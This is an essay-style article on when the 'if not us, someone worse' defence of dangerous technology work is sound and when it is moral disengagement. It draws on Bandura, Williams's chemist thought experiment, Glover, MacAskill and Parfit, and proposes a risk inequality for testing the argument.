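# "If not us, someone worse": when technologists' appeal to worse rivals is sound and when it is moral disengagement

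## The argument and Bandura's theory of moral disengagement

People who build dangerous technology often defend their work by saying that someone less careful would otherwise do it. This defence is common in weapons programmes, firms that sell software to armies, and companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In full, the worse-rival argument is that a person or company may take part in dangerous development because someone worse would otherwise do it, so taking part improves the outcome.

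The appeal to a worse rival is sometimes a form of moral disengagement. Albert Bandura (1925–2021), a psychologist at Stanford University, used that term for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for conduct that breaks their own standards, and one of the ways he listed is comparing the conduct with something worse. But the argument is sometimes correct. If a rival is real, careless and close to finishing, staying out also harms people. Telling the cases apart takes some psychology and many facts about the rival.

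### Two arguments that sound alike

An arms dealer sells rifles to a militia and says that if he had refused, another dealer would have sold it the same rifles within the week. This is the no-difference argument, which holds that taking part is excusable because someone else would do the same thing anyway. The dealer can claim at most that his sale added no harm, not that it made anything better. Experimental economists call this defence the replacement excuse when someone uses it to justify a self-interested act.

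Suppose an engineer signs a contract to build a face-recognition system for a city's police. She says her only competitor would store every face indefinitely, while her system deletes them after thirty days. She is using the worse-rival argument to claim that the city is better off because she signed.

Her argument depends on everything the dealer's does, because if nobody else would have built the system, she is the reason it exists. It also depends on the competitor being worse and on her signature keeping the competitor out. If the competitor still sells its own system to the same police force, she has added a second system without preventing the competitor's.

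In conversation, people switch between the two. Someone who starts with "better us than them" but cannot say what "they" would do differently may fall back on "it was going to happen anyway". The speaker has then replaced a reason with an excuse, and the change is easy to miss because the tone stays the same.

### How people switch off self-condemnation

Bandura's theory starts with why people ordinarily behave well. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes how people acquire moral standards as they grow up, watch their own conduct, judge it against those standards, and reward or punish themselves with self-respect or self-condemnation. Bandura called these reactions self-sanctions. People hold back from wrongdoing because they foresee how they would feel about themselves afterwards.

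However, the standards affect conduct only when something activates them. People can hold a standard, apply it sincerely in most of their lives, and still keep it from applying to a particular act. For Bandura, this explains how considerate people can do serious harm without any change of character. He listed eight mechanisms, which act on four things: the conduct, the person's part in it, its consequences, and the people it hurts.

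- Moral justification: presenting harmful conduct as serving a worthy end.
- Euphemistic labelling: giving the conduct a harmless name, as when armies call dead civilians "collateral damage".
- Advantageous comparison: making one's conduct look acceptable by setting it beside something worse.
- Displacement of responsibility: treating one's conduct as dictated by an authority or by circumstances, such as a race.
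- Diffusion of responsibility: feeling little responsibility because many people each contribute a part.
- Disregard or distortion of consequences: looking away from the harm, playing it down, or disputing the evidence for it.
- Dehumanisation: regarding the victims as less than human.
- Attribution of blame: holding the victims responsible for what happens to them.

### The four mechanisms closest to the argument

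Moral justification corresponds to the worse-rival argument's goal of preventing a worse outcome. Bandura's main example is the soldier. Armies turn peaceful civilians into fighters without changing their personalities or moral standards, by redefining killing so that recruits see themselves as resisting oppressors or preserving peace. Bandura considered moral justification, euphemism and comparison the most powerful set of mechanisms because they remove guilt and also add pride. The no-difference argument can at best relieve the arms dealer of guilt, whereas the engineer with her thirty-day deletion rule can feel that she is doing good, and will probably work harder as a result.

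Advantageous comparison corresponds to the claim that the rival is worse. Bandura gives two sorts of example. In one, the speaker only contrasts his conduct with someone else's, without suggesting that the other would take his place. Frank Terpil, a former employee of the US Central Intelligence Agency, became an arms dealer and supplied torture equipment to Idi Amin's Uganda. Asked whether he had qualms, he pointed to the staff of Dow Chemical, who made napalm and, he supposed, felt no more responsible than he did. There was no suggestion that Dow would have equipped Amin's torturers if Terpil had declined. The entry *Moral Disengagement* on the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped offers a line of the same type: "My product kills people, but not as many as cigarettes do."

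Another of Bandura's examples is the American war in Vietnam, whose defenders minimised the destruction by presenting the intervention as saving the population from Communist enslavement. That defence includes a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the United States had not taken part. Whether it was a good defence depends on disputed history. The worse-rival argument also includes a counterfactual, and its merit likewise depends on the facts. Terpil's remark could not excuse him even if everything he believed about Dow were true, whereas the engineer's claim, if true, counts in her favour.

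Bandura wrote that exonerating comparison relies heavily on utilitarian justification, which weighs the suffering an action causes against the suffering it prevents. He described two judgements that make the comparison persuasive. People first judge that non-violent options will not work. They then compare their own conduct with what their adversaries are doing or may do, and conclude that "one's injurious actions will prevent more human suffering than they cause". The worse-rival argument is almost identical, with dangerous development in place of violence.

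Bandura distrusted such calculations, which he called "quite slippery", for several reasons. The future is uncertain, so any forecast leaves room for bias. The people who gather information about a threat may have a policy to defend. Someone who already prefers the violent option tends to rate the threat as more serious. Loose historical parallels also distort judgment. In an experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people favoured more intervention in an imaginary crisis when the description recalled Munich in 1938 than when it recalled Vietnam. Still, Bandura wrote that such calculations are "often suspect", a much weaker claim than that they are always wrong.

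Displacement of responsibility corresponds to the premise that the technology will come whatever one does. The classic evidence is Stanley Milgram's research on obedience, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give what they believed were painful electric shocks and told them that he took full responsibility. Bandura added that real authorities seldom accept blame so openly. They prefer to hint, and they take care not to learn too much. In his account, the most useful functionaries are conscientious about their duties to superiors but feel no accountability for the effects of their acts. A technical race can take the superior's place, in which case "We have no choice, they are six months behind us" has the same structure as "I had my orders".

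Bandura was not quite consistent in how he classified compulsion by circumstances. The 1999 article puts it under attribution of blame, but his questionnaire for children, described below, has an item on bad living conditions under displacement. The appeal to a race seems to fit better under displacement, since the racer blames the situation and not the victims.

Diffusion of responsibility corresponds to the thought that one's own share is small and easy to replace. Bandura named three sources of it: division of labour, group decisions and collective action. He found a network of manufacturers, warehouse operators, licence brokers, shippers and former officials behind Terpil, each of whom could see himself as a decent practitioner of a legitimate trade. Bandura tested the idea in a 1975 experiment with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson. Participants supervised a team of problem-solvers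 and chose how strongly to shock them for mistakes, though no shocks were actually delivered. They chose stronger shocks when a group set the level jointly than when each person was individually responsible. Hagendorff (2020) argues in *AI virtues* that the complexity of AI technology and of the organisations around it has a similar effect on developers and can detach individuals from a sense of obligation.

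Displacement and diffusion of responsibility are hard to reconcile with the rest of the worse-rival argument. If an engineer had no choice, she cannot take credit for choosing well, and if her share in the project is too small to deserve blame, it is probably too small to have made the project safer. Someone who claims both to be powerless and to be making the decisive difference has not thought the argument through, or is using it for some purpose other than deciding what to do.

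### What the studies measured

Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues tested the theory on 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 in a community near Rome (*Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, 1996). The pupils rated their agreement with 32 statements, four for each mechanism. One statement for the comparison mechanism, for example, was that taking things from a shop is not very serious compared with the illegal things other people do. The researchers then collected reports of the pupils' behaviour from the pupils themselves, their mothers, their teachers and their classmates.

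Pupils who accepted more of the statements tended to behave worse. The correlation with self-reported aggression was 0.52 in elementary school and 0.36 in junior high school, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Children who accept excuses may just be inclined to tick "agree", so reports from other people are better evidence. Acceptance of the statements also correlated modestly with classmates' ratings of aggression (0.46 in elementary school and 0.29 in junior high) and with mothers' reports of delinquency (0.20 and 0.27).

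The researchers also broke the score into groups of mechanisms. Reinterpreting the conduct (justification, euphemism and comparison together) correlated with delinquency at 0.42, and blurring responsibility (displacement and diffusion) at 0.19. Squaring these correlations shows that the first group can account for about 18 per cent of the variation in delinquency between pupils, and the second for less than 4 per cent. If adults resemble these children, claiming a noble purpose matters more than claiming to have had no choice. However, the 0.42 cannot be attributed to comparison alone, and comparison was one of the mechanisms the pupils used least.

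All the measurements came from a single period, so they cannot show whether the excuses led to the fighting or the fighting to the excuses. Bandura and colleagues urged caution on this point. They tried two alternative models in which a general proneness to aggression came first. Both fitted the data poorly, but that rules out only those two. They relied on laboratory experiments like the one with the shocks for the direction of cause, though they conceded earlier in the article that such experiments had mostly assumed the self-excusing thoughts without measuring them. The link between the experimental finding that certain conditions make people harsher and the questionnaire finding that certain thoughts accompany bad behaviour is therefore partly inference.

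In the second study, *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) compared three groups of staff at prisons in three Southern US states: the teams that carry out executions, the support teams that comfort the families of the victims and of the condemned, and guards who take no part. They interviewed nearly 250 people, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff*. According to La Nación's report *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, the questionnaire had 19 statements, including that the Bible requires murder to be avenged and that murderers have forfeited the right to live.

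The execution teams scored highest on moral, social and economic justifications, on disowning responsibility and on dehumanisation. The support teams rejected such statements, as did the uninvolved guards, though less firmly. Bandura's encyclopedia entry *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* describes how the work of strapping down the prisoner is divided by body part, with one officer for the left leg, another for the right, and so on up to the head. A guard at San Quentin prison in California, who had strapped legs in 126 executions, said "I wasn't the executioner." Members of the support teams became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, which Bandura attributed to hearing families describe the murders.

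People who already believe in the death penalty may be more likely to join execution teams, in which case the job did not produce their views. Stephen Butterfill raises this selection objection in his lecture notes *Moral Disengagement* and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has ruled it out. The drift among support staff is some evidence against it, but families' accounts of a murder also contain information about the murder, and that information might change a person's mind about execution.

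Butterfill finds better support in a study by Alfred McAlister, Bandura and Steven Owen (2006), who measured moral disengagement in the United States before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Disengagement rose, the rise was associated with greater support for military force, and the attacks appeared to affect that support only through disengagement. This answers the worry about who chooses which job, but it leaves another open, because the attacks also changed the facts. An American who agreed more readily in October 2001 that force can be necessary to protect people may have been making excuses or responding to the news.

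The study closest to the subject of technology companies is White, Bandura and Bero's *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009). The researchers took internal papers and public statements about research from four industries (tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride, and the industries whose dust causes the lung disease silicosis) and coded them for the mechanisms of moral disengagement. Each industry used all but one of the mechanisms. The internal papers are valuable because people wrote them without expecting the public to read them. But coding a sentence as moral disengagement doesn't show that it eased anyone's conscience, and a sentence prepared for a regulator or a court may never have done so. The researchers also chose industries whose products or practices were harmful to health. A falsely accused firm would also dispute the evidence and cite the benefits of its product, so without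 such firms for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the language is specific to firms that have done harm.

Questionnaires are also of limited use for assessing one person's use of one argument. A high score indicates a general readiness to accept excuses, whereas Bandura's theory describes how a person, on a particular occasion, faces an act she would condemn and finds a way around the condemnation. Celia Moore and colleagues, who built a widely used scale for adults, say that it measures a propensity. A physicist's score therefore can't establish whether he is right about a particular bomb or fooling himself.

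### The objection that the theory assumes the answer

On the children's questionnaire, agreeing with a justification raises the disengagement score by the same amount whether the justification is true or false. The first statement is "It is alright to fight to protect your friends." Many thoughtful people agree, and they may well be right if a gang is beating up their friend. Another item is that children are not at fault for misbehaving if their parents force them too much, which is close to the principle by which courts excuse acts done under threat.

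The main objection to using Bandura's theory to judge anyone is that it assumes the conduct is wrong. He defines the conduct from the start as "harmful", "reprehensible" or "inhumane", and few readers will disagree about his examples (death camps, torture equipment, cigarettes). Once the wrongness of an act is settled, any reason for it looks like an excuse. With a worse-rival argument, whether the act is wrong is still in dispute, so the theory cannot be used to tell whether the person has a reason or a rationalisation. Bandura mentioned in passing that just war principles exist to specify when force is justified, but he moved straight on to how easily people abuse them and offered no test of his own.

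In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most people who commit violence feel at the time that it is right, even obligatory. On their account, the perpetrator's moral sense motivates the violence. A man avenging his brother has no self-condemnation to suppress, so Bandura's theory of how people suppress it misdescribes him. Many weapons builders might likewise say that they never thought their work was wrong.

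Bandura's defenders can reply in several ways. I think the best is to define disengagement by the person's own standards rather than the observer's. On this definition, people disengage when they first judge "it would be wrong for me to do this" and then, because they want to do it, move to "it isn't wrong" or "it isn't really my doing". The avenging brother then falls outside the theory and is not a counterexample to it. The drawback of this narrower definition is that researchers must know what people thought beforehand, which neither the Italian questionnaire nor the prison one recorded.

 

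They can also check whether the argument is applied selectively. Bandura observed that adversaries treat their own violence as righteous and condemn the same violence in their enemies. Someone who sincerely holds a principle will let others invoke it too, so it is fair to ask a company that cites a worse rival whether it would accept the same argument from that rival, which very likely sees some competitor of its own as worse.

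Fiske and Rai's view is closer to Bandura's than it looks. *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* says that moral justification does two things: it enlists a person's morality in support of the enterprise and silences their objections to the means. An executioner can be sincerely committed to public safety and still need to quiet his objections to strapping a prisoner down. Since conviction and disengagement can coexist, evidence that someone is sincere does not settle whether they are morally disengaged.

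None of these replies gives the theory a way to tell whether a justification is true. Psychology can't provide one, because whether a competitor would have built the system, and how badly, are facts about the competitor.

### Two separate questions

Anyone assessing a worse-rival argument therefore has to ask two separate questions. The first is whether the argument is true, which depends on external facts such as the replacement probability (the chance that someone else does the work if this person or company declines) and what the replacement would do differently. The second is whether the argument guides the person's decision or makes a decision she has already taken easier to live with, and the evidence for that is in her conduct. The argument can be true even if she has a self-serving motive for using it and did not rely on its truth.

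The engineer with the police contract can illustrate all four combinations.

Suppose the competitor really would store every face indefinitely, and she read its earlier contracts before taking the job. She has the thirty-day limit written into her own contract and tells the city that she will withdraw if it drops the limit. In this case her argument is true, and she is basing her decisions on it.

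Suppose instead that the competitor is just as bad, but she never checked. She wanted the fee, heard a rumour about the other firm and found it comforting. The city is still better off because she signed, but she was lucky. She would have said the same about a competitor with an excellent record. People tend to overlook this combination of a sound argument and a self-serving motive. Critics who expose the motive feel that they have refuted the argument, while her defenders feel that she is cleared once they show the argument is sound.

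In a third version, she investigates carefully and concludes that the competitor will take the contract, but its directors have privately decided to leave the business. Her argument is false, though she made an honest mistake. When she learns the truth, she goes back to the city and asks whether it needs the system at all.

In the last version, newspapers had reported the competitor's withdrawal before she signed, but she still tells her staff that someone worse would otherwise have the contract. The argument is false and now serves only to keep everyone comfortable.

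### Four signs of disengagement

The engineer's own account of her motives is weak evidence, because a successful rationalisation feels like a reason to the person who makes it. Her conduct is easier to observe than her motives. Four signs suggest that someone is using a worse-rival argument as an excuse, but each also has innocent explanations that need ruling out.

One sign of moral disengagement is that the person making the argument hasn't checked its premise about the rival. Someone whose decision rests on a rival's progress has a strong reason to find out how far the rival has got. Terpil said of the uses of his weapons, "I don't ever want to know that," and Bandura described officials who avoid asking obvious questions so that they won't learn the answers. Secrecy can make checking impossible, especially in wartime, so it matters whether the person tried to check and, if they failed,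 how confidently they still spoke about the rival.

One sign of moral disengagement is that a person's conduct does not change when the premise fails. Someone acting on the argument should at least reconsider if the rival gives up or turns out never to have existed. This sign carries more weight than the others because it is the closest to an experiment. The stated reason disappears, and one can see whether the behaviour stops. Bandura's account of routine suggests why it often continues. Once a task has been divided into parts, people attend to doing their part well and stop thinking about what the whole is for. The person may have a second good reason for carrying on, which is more credible if they gave it before the first one failed.

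In moral disengagement, people choose a comparison that flatters them. Almost any conduct looks decent beside an alarming enough alternative, and Bandura noted that the more flagrant the contrast, the more benevolent one's own conduct appears. The relevant comparison is with whoever would probably have done the work instead, who may be a competitor of about the same caution. If an engineer's rival bidder was a firm across town, she should compare herself with that firm rather than with a dictatorship's secret police.

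Failing to examine alternatives can be a sign of moral disengagement. The worse-rival argument usually presents two options, building the technology or leaving it to someone worse. There are normally others, such as refusing in public, pressing for a law that binds both competitors, seeking an agreement with the rival, or working on defences. These may all be hopeless, but Bandura describes people coming to accept violence by first judging the peaceful options ineffective. Someone who has made that judgement honestly can usually say which options she considered and why she thought each would fail.

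## A chemist offered a job in a weapons laboratory: Bernard Williams's thought experiment

People rarely know for certain what a rival would do. The British philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case in which the facts about the rival are given, leaving only the moral question. He published it in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Williams attacks it. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's welfare.

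George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. Poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife supports the family, and the strain of this is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that he isn't keen on them either, but George's refusal will not make the job or the laboratory go away. He also knows that the post will otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. He is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

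The older chemist uses the no-difference argument when he says the laboratory will not go away, and the worse-rival argument when he says the other man is more zealous.

A utilitarian will tell George to take the job, because his family gets an income, the weapons research goes more slowly, and the main loser is the other candidate. Williams agreed that this answer is obviously right on utilitarian assumptions, and he rejected two easy ways to avoid it. A utilitarian who thinks accepting is best can't give much weight to George's distress at doing work he hates, because they must regard that distress as based on an error. George is also too obscure for his choice to set a precedent that others would follow.

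### Integrity and negative responsibility

Williams rejected both the utilitarian answer and the way utilitarians reach it. He argued that anyone who judges acts only by their outcomes has to accept negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. On this doctrine, if George turns down the job, he is as responsible for the other man's extra progress as if he had made it himself.

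Williams compared George with Jim, who arrives in a South American town on a botanical expedition and finds soldiers about to shoot twenty Indians as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let Jim shoot one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the others go free, and if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Their deaths would then result from Jim's refusal, but Jim would not have made Pedro shoot. Williams wrote that if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying, like most people who use the phrase. Likewise, the zealous chemist has his own aims, and George does not cause them by turning down the job.

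George's opposition to these weapons is what Williams called a commitment, a project with which a person identifies so deeply that it is part of what his life is about. A utilitarian counts George's satisfaction in living by it as one item in a total, and expects him to set the commitment aside when the total favors taking the job. But other people's projects largely determine that total, including the government's wish for weapons and the rival's enthusiasm for making them. Williams called this demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". It also means that George has a stronger reason to do weapons work when the people around him are worse, so anyone could recruit him by pointing to a frightening enough rival.

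Williams concluded that the utilitarian solution would be wrong in George's case but probably right in Jim's, though not obviously so. He therefore didn't treat integrity as overriding every other consideration, and he left open why it has less force for Jim. He suggested that it may matter that the people at risk are actual and present rather than hypothetical or future. The size and certainty of the benefit must matter too, since Jim saves nineteen people who are standing in front of him, whereas George delays some research by an amount that nobody has estimated.

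In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2013) grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but holds that the objection does not apply to many people who consider a controversial career. Some have no deep commitment against the work, and others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. Suppose a campaigner hates oil companies because she cares about the people climate change will hurt, but she could help those people more by working for an oil company and giving away her salary. Integrity would then require her to revise her attitude to the job. MacAskill's historical example is Friedrich Engels, who worked for years in a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx's research.

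MacAskill doesn't apply this reasoning to George, but one could. If George opposes chemical weapons only because of what they do to their victims, and his presence really would slow their development, his own commitment seems to favour taking the job. If he objects to making such weapons himself, whatever anyone else does, the reasoning doesn't apply. Williams raised a similar question about Jim, asking how far an objection to killing people is simply an objection to their being killed. Engels is also an imperfect parallel, because he earned money in one place and spent it on his cause in another, while George would spend every working day on the weapons he opposes.

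Utilitarians still contest the point. Venkatesh's *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* defends the theory against three influential objections he finds in Williams's essay, starting with the one about integrity.

### The reply that George is keeping his hands clean

A utilitarian can answer that if George refuses, the laboratory gets a keener chemist, future victims face worse weapons, and the only gain is George's clear conscience. Williams anticipated this charge, which he called "self-indulgent squeamishness", and replied that it persuades only someone who already sees the situation as a utilitarian does. A utilitarian would have George regard his revulsion as an unpleasant experience, to be weighed against other people's much larger interests, but George regards it as a sign that the work is wrong. Calling him squeamish doesn't settle whether he is right, which is the point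 in dispute.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover replied in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975; published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). The paper opens with a scientist very like George, who admits that his country would do better not to research chemical and biological weapons but correctly says that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover observed that if this excuse is good, it covers almost any wicked job, since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber.

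Glover named Williams's position the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. In his view, people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone may recoil from experiments on animals, think about what medicine has learned from them, and decide that the first reaction was exaggerated. It is also hard to tell which feelings deserve moral weight. An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty about lying in bed on Sunday, and his guilt may feel exactly like a believer's. Glover also doubted the common doctrine on which the principle depends, that a harmful act is worse than a deliberate omission with the same foreseen result.

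His warning against being possessive about one's virtue comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave to a beggar. Other sinners catch hold of her to be pulled out too. She kicks them away, saying that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

Glover judged acts separately from the people who did them. If Jim refused to shoot and said he couldn't bring himself to do it, Glover would think a splendid trait of character had influenced him too strongly. If Jim said he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and meant to preserve his integrity even if nineteen people died, the story of the onion would apply. One can likewise admire George for refusing and still think he chose wrongly.

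The charge of self-indulgence is weaker against George than against Jim, though. If Jim refused to kill, the harm would fall entirely on the people against the wall, whereas George would bear much of the harm of his refusal himself, through unemployment and ill health, even if his family shared it.

### How much George would change

Glover preferred to challenge the scientist on the consequences. He argued that accepting the job could have worse total effects than refusing it, even if someone else would otherwise do the work. If the scientist declines, he may find more useful research, which a rival who cared less about being useful might not do if turned down for the job. Refusing on principle also has a small influence on colleagues and lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and works as slowly as he can without losing the job, he has to deceive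 his employers every day, and deceit is hard to confine to one part of his life. He may also come to feel disgusted with himself, which Glover took seriously because he thought acting morally generally requires self-respect.

Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called them spirals. In a run on a currency, each person who stops buying it lowers confidence, so still fewer people buy. Refusals in a profession might work the same way, each making the next one easier, until a laboratory has trouble filling its posts. Glover conceded that nobody can usually say where a spiral begins or how fast it will go, and that the side effects don't always favour refusal. A scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work might do better to accept. George nearly fits this description, so after counting the side effects Glover may well return to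 the answer that Williams rejected.

Replaceability is MacAskill's term for the fact that a job usually gets done whether or not a particular person takes it. If a doctor at a charity saves ten lives a week, and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm. If the zealous chemist would have advanced the weapons by two years and George advances them by one, George has delayed them by a year. MacAskill argues that when someone does no more harm than the replacement would, and nobody ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise, the case resembles Jim's, and the usual objection to harming people no longer applies.

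MacAskill offers Oskar Schindler as proof that working for an immoral organisation can be admirable. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. The example is persuasive because he saved so many people and really did run the factories badly, so it supports only those who can show something similar. MacAskill does not defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, no matter who would otherwise take the job.

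The subtraction is also harder than it looks. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises comparing a worker with a single replacement, because in reality a chain of replacements follows. Nobody in Williams's story asks what the zealous chemist will do if George takes the post. If he goes into paint manufacture, George has done some good. If he joins another weapons laboratory and displaces a half-hearted candidate there, George has only changed which laboratory employs him.

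80,000 Hours, the careers charity that Todd and MacAskill founded, later qualified its own view of replaceability. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it warns that people need a detailed analysis before they can be confident that they would have little impact because someone would replace them. It advises asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, and adds that people who fit a position well are probably not especially replaceable. By that reasoning, the better weapons scientists are at the work, the less they can say that someone else would have done it.

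### Harm that several people do together

Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be a mistake to ask only what one person's act changes. An act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, explains that Parfit relied mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harm, where there are more than enough causes to bring the harm about. Tomlin (2022), in *Impure Non-Identity Problem*, gives the example of five men who stab Julius Caesar at once, each inflicting a wound that would kill him by itself. Each man can truly say that Caesar would have died without his blow, but together they killed him.

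Glover had discussed a related case, in which each person's share of the harm is too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. Every bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers again lose their whole lunch, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch.

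These arguments count against a chemist who says only that the laboratory will not go away. Each member of its staff could say the same, and together they make the weapons. But the arguments do not defeat the worse-rival argument, because George also says that his taking the job will reduce the harm, which none of Caesar's killers could say.

Parfit (1988) later withdrew his claim in *What We Together Do*, saying that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. Petersson still defends the view that an act can be wrong as one of a harmful set, without holding that merely taking part has any moral weight. The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's original view and suggests that people's intentions determine whether they act wrongly. If so, a chemist who joins to hold the work back differs from a colleague who joins for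 the salary, but George's case remains unclear because he would be joining for both reasons.

The most useful account for someone who decides to accept the job is *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. They have in mind cases such as aid workers who make deals with militias to reach the wounded. They hold that contributing to wrongdoing is "still wrong in itself" but can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. According to the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, they distinguish people with no causal part in a harm, blameless and blameworthy contributors, and full partners, and treat the excuse of a lesser evil separately. Someone can therefore be complicit and have that excuse.

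On this view George may take the job, but his reason against it remains. He has grounds for regret and should keep looking for a way out. He must also show that the job is the only way to get the benefit, which is the weakest point in the older chemist's case. Williams admitted that his example might arbitrarily restrict the alternatives. The older man has enough influence to place George in the laboratory, so he could perhaps place another cautious chemist who has no objection to working there.

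### Seven conditions for a sound argument

The dispute about George yields a set of conditions. A worse-rival argument is sound only if all of them hold.

1. The rival exists. Williams settles this by stipulation, although even George has only one man's word for it, and that man wants him to accept.

2. The rival would do the work if we did not. A rival may exist and lack the money, the skill or the wish to take our place. Todd's chain of replacements also belongs here, because a rival whom we keep out of one post may do the same harm in another.

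3. The rival is worse by a margin that matters. George has a reason against the work that comes from his integrity, and Lepora and Goodin would add that complicity is wrong in itself. A trivial improvement can't outweigh these. Saving nineteen people probably can.

4. Our taking part does not itself add danger. A respected scientist who joins a weapons programme may make it more respectable, and an extra competitor in a race may make the others hurry.

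5. We behave better when that is costly. The good that George can do consists in working less zealously than the other man, and he has to keep this up when his supervisor complains and when promotion depends on results. MacAskill recognises that an idealist in a lucrative profession may burn out or absorb the values of colleagues, and he suggests public pledges as a safeguard. A secret plan to go slow has no such protection.

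6. No better option is open. The older chemist offers George two, but an agreement between rivals or a public refusal may do more good than either quiet acceptance or quiet withdrawal.

7. The permission ends when a premise fails. If only a greater good makes the wrong acceptable, nothing makes it acceptable once that good is gone. Should the zealous chemist take up dentistry, George has to think again, however well he has settled in.

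### The test as an inequality

Several of these conditions are matters of degree, and a weakness in one can cancel a strength in another, as when a dreadful rival is unlikely to act. It therefore helps to combine the conditions in a single comparison of risks. Shrader-Frechette (1987) proposed something similar in answer to Parfit, arguing that probabilistic risk assessment handles very small effects on very large numbers of people better than his theory does.

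Take one specified disaster, such as an accidental release that kills thousands of people, over a fixed period. Let r be the replacement probability. The argument passes if

(risk if we take part) + (risk added by our entry) < r × (risk if the rival replaces us) + (1 − r) × (risk if nobody does)

The left side is the danger if we go ahead. Its first term is the risk from the work we do, and its second is the risk our involvement adds elsewhere, for instance by hurrying competitors or because the rival keeps working too. The right side is the danger if we decline. The rival steps in with probability r, and nobody does with probability 1 − r. Some risk may remain even if nobody steps in, perhaps because older stocks of the weapon still exist.

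As an invented example, suppose that the risk is 8% if we take part, 12% if the rival replaces us and 5% if nobody does the work, and that r is 0.7. The right side is then 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 5% = 9.9%. Since our own risk is 8%, the argument passes if our entry adds less than 1.9 percentage points.

Suppose that r is only 0.3. The right side becomes 3.6% plus 3.5%, or 7.1%, which is below our 8%, so the argument fails even if our entry adds no danger. The rival is as bad as before but is now unlikely to act. With these risks, the argument succeeds only if r is above 3/7, or about 43%. If our entry adds one percentage point of danger, r has to exceed 4/7, or about 57%.

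If our own risk is really 10%, the argument fails even at r = 0.7, because 10% is more than 9.9%. A developer who thinks her risk is 8% has to be underestimating it by only two percentage points for this to happen.

Several smaller errors can together have the same effect. Suppose the developer claims the original figures and says her entry adds nothing, so she passes by 1.9 points. In fact, r is 0.6, the rival's risk is 11%, her own is 8.5%, and her entry adds half a point. The right side is then 8.6% and the left side is 9%, so she fails. None of these mistakes would look dishonest, but they all favour her. There is some reason to expect errors in that direction. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, criticising MacAskill's advice on lucrative careers, says people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for the harm, because they share responsibility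 for it with others.

The no-difference argument can never pass this test if the world is safer when nobody does the work. Suppose the rival's risk is 8%, the same as ours. The right side then equals 8% only when r is 1, and is lower for any smaller r. The two sides are at best equal, which is the arms dealer's position. For George, the older chemist's assurance sets r at 1, so he only has to ask whether his own risk, plus whatever his joining adds, is lower than the other candidate's.

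How people decline also affects the numbers. If a quiet refusal leaves r at 0.7, but a public one persuades enough colleagues to lower it to 0.4, the right side falls from 9.9% to 7.8%. Our 8% then exceeds it, so refusing in public is safer. Considering this one extra option changes the answer, even though the people and the rival are the same. A proposed agreement needs its own calculation, since it may fail or the rival may cheat.

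Passing the test shows that the expected harm is lower if we take part. It doesn't show that George has to accept, because the inequality has no term for integrity or for the wrong of complicity. Someone who gives these weight will want to pass by a clear margin. The result also holds only while the figures stay the same. If the rival gives up two years later and nobody takes his place, r drops to zero and the right side to 5%. A developer who was justified in starting at 8% then needs a different reason to continue.

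## Experiments on "if I don't do it, someone else will"

Nobody can observe what George would have done if the zealous chemist had never existed, but experimental economists can approximate that comparison. They offer many people the same profitable but harmful choice and randomly assign which of them can be replaced. Some participants decide alone, so the harm happens only if they choose it. Others know that if they refuse, another participant may take the money and cause the harm. If people choose the harm more often in the second group, and nothing else differs between the groups, the replacement excuse is probably the reason.

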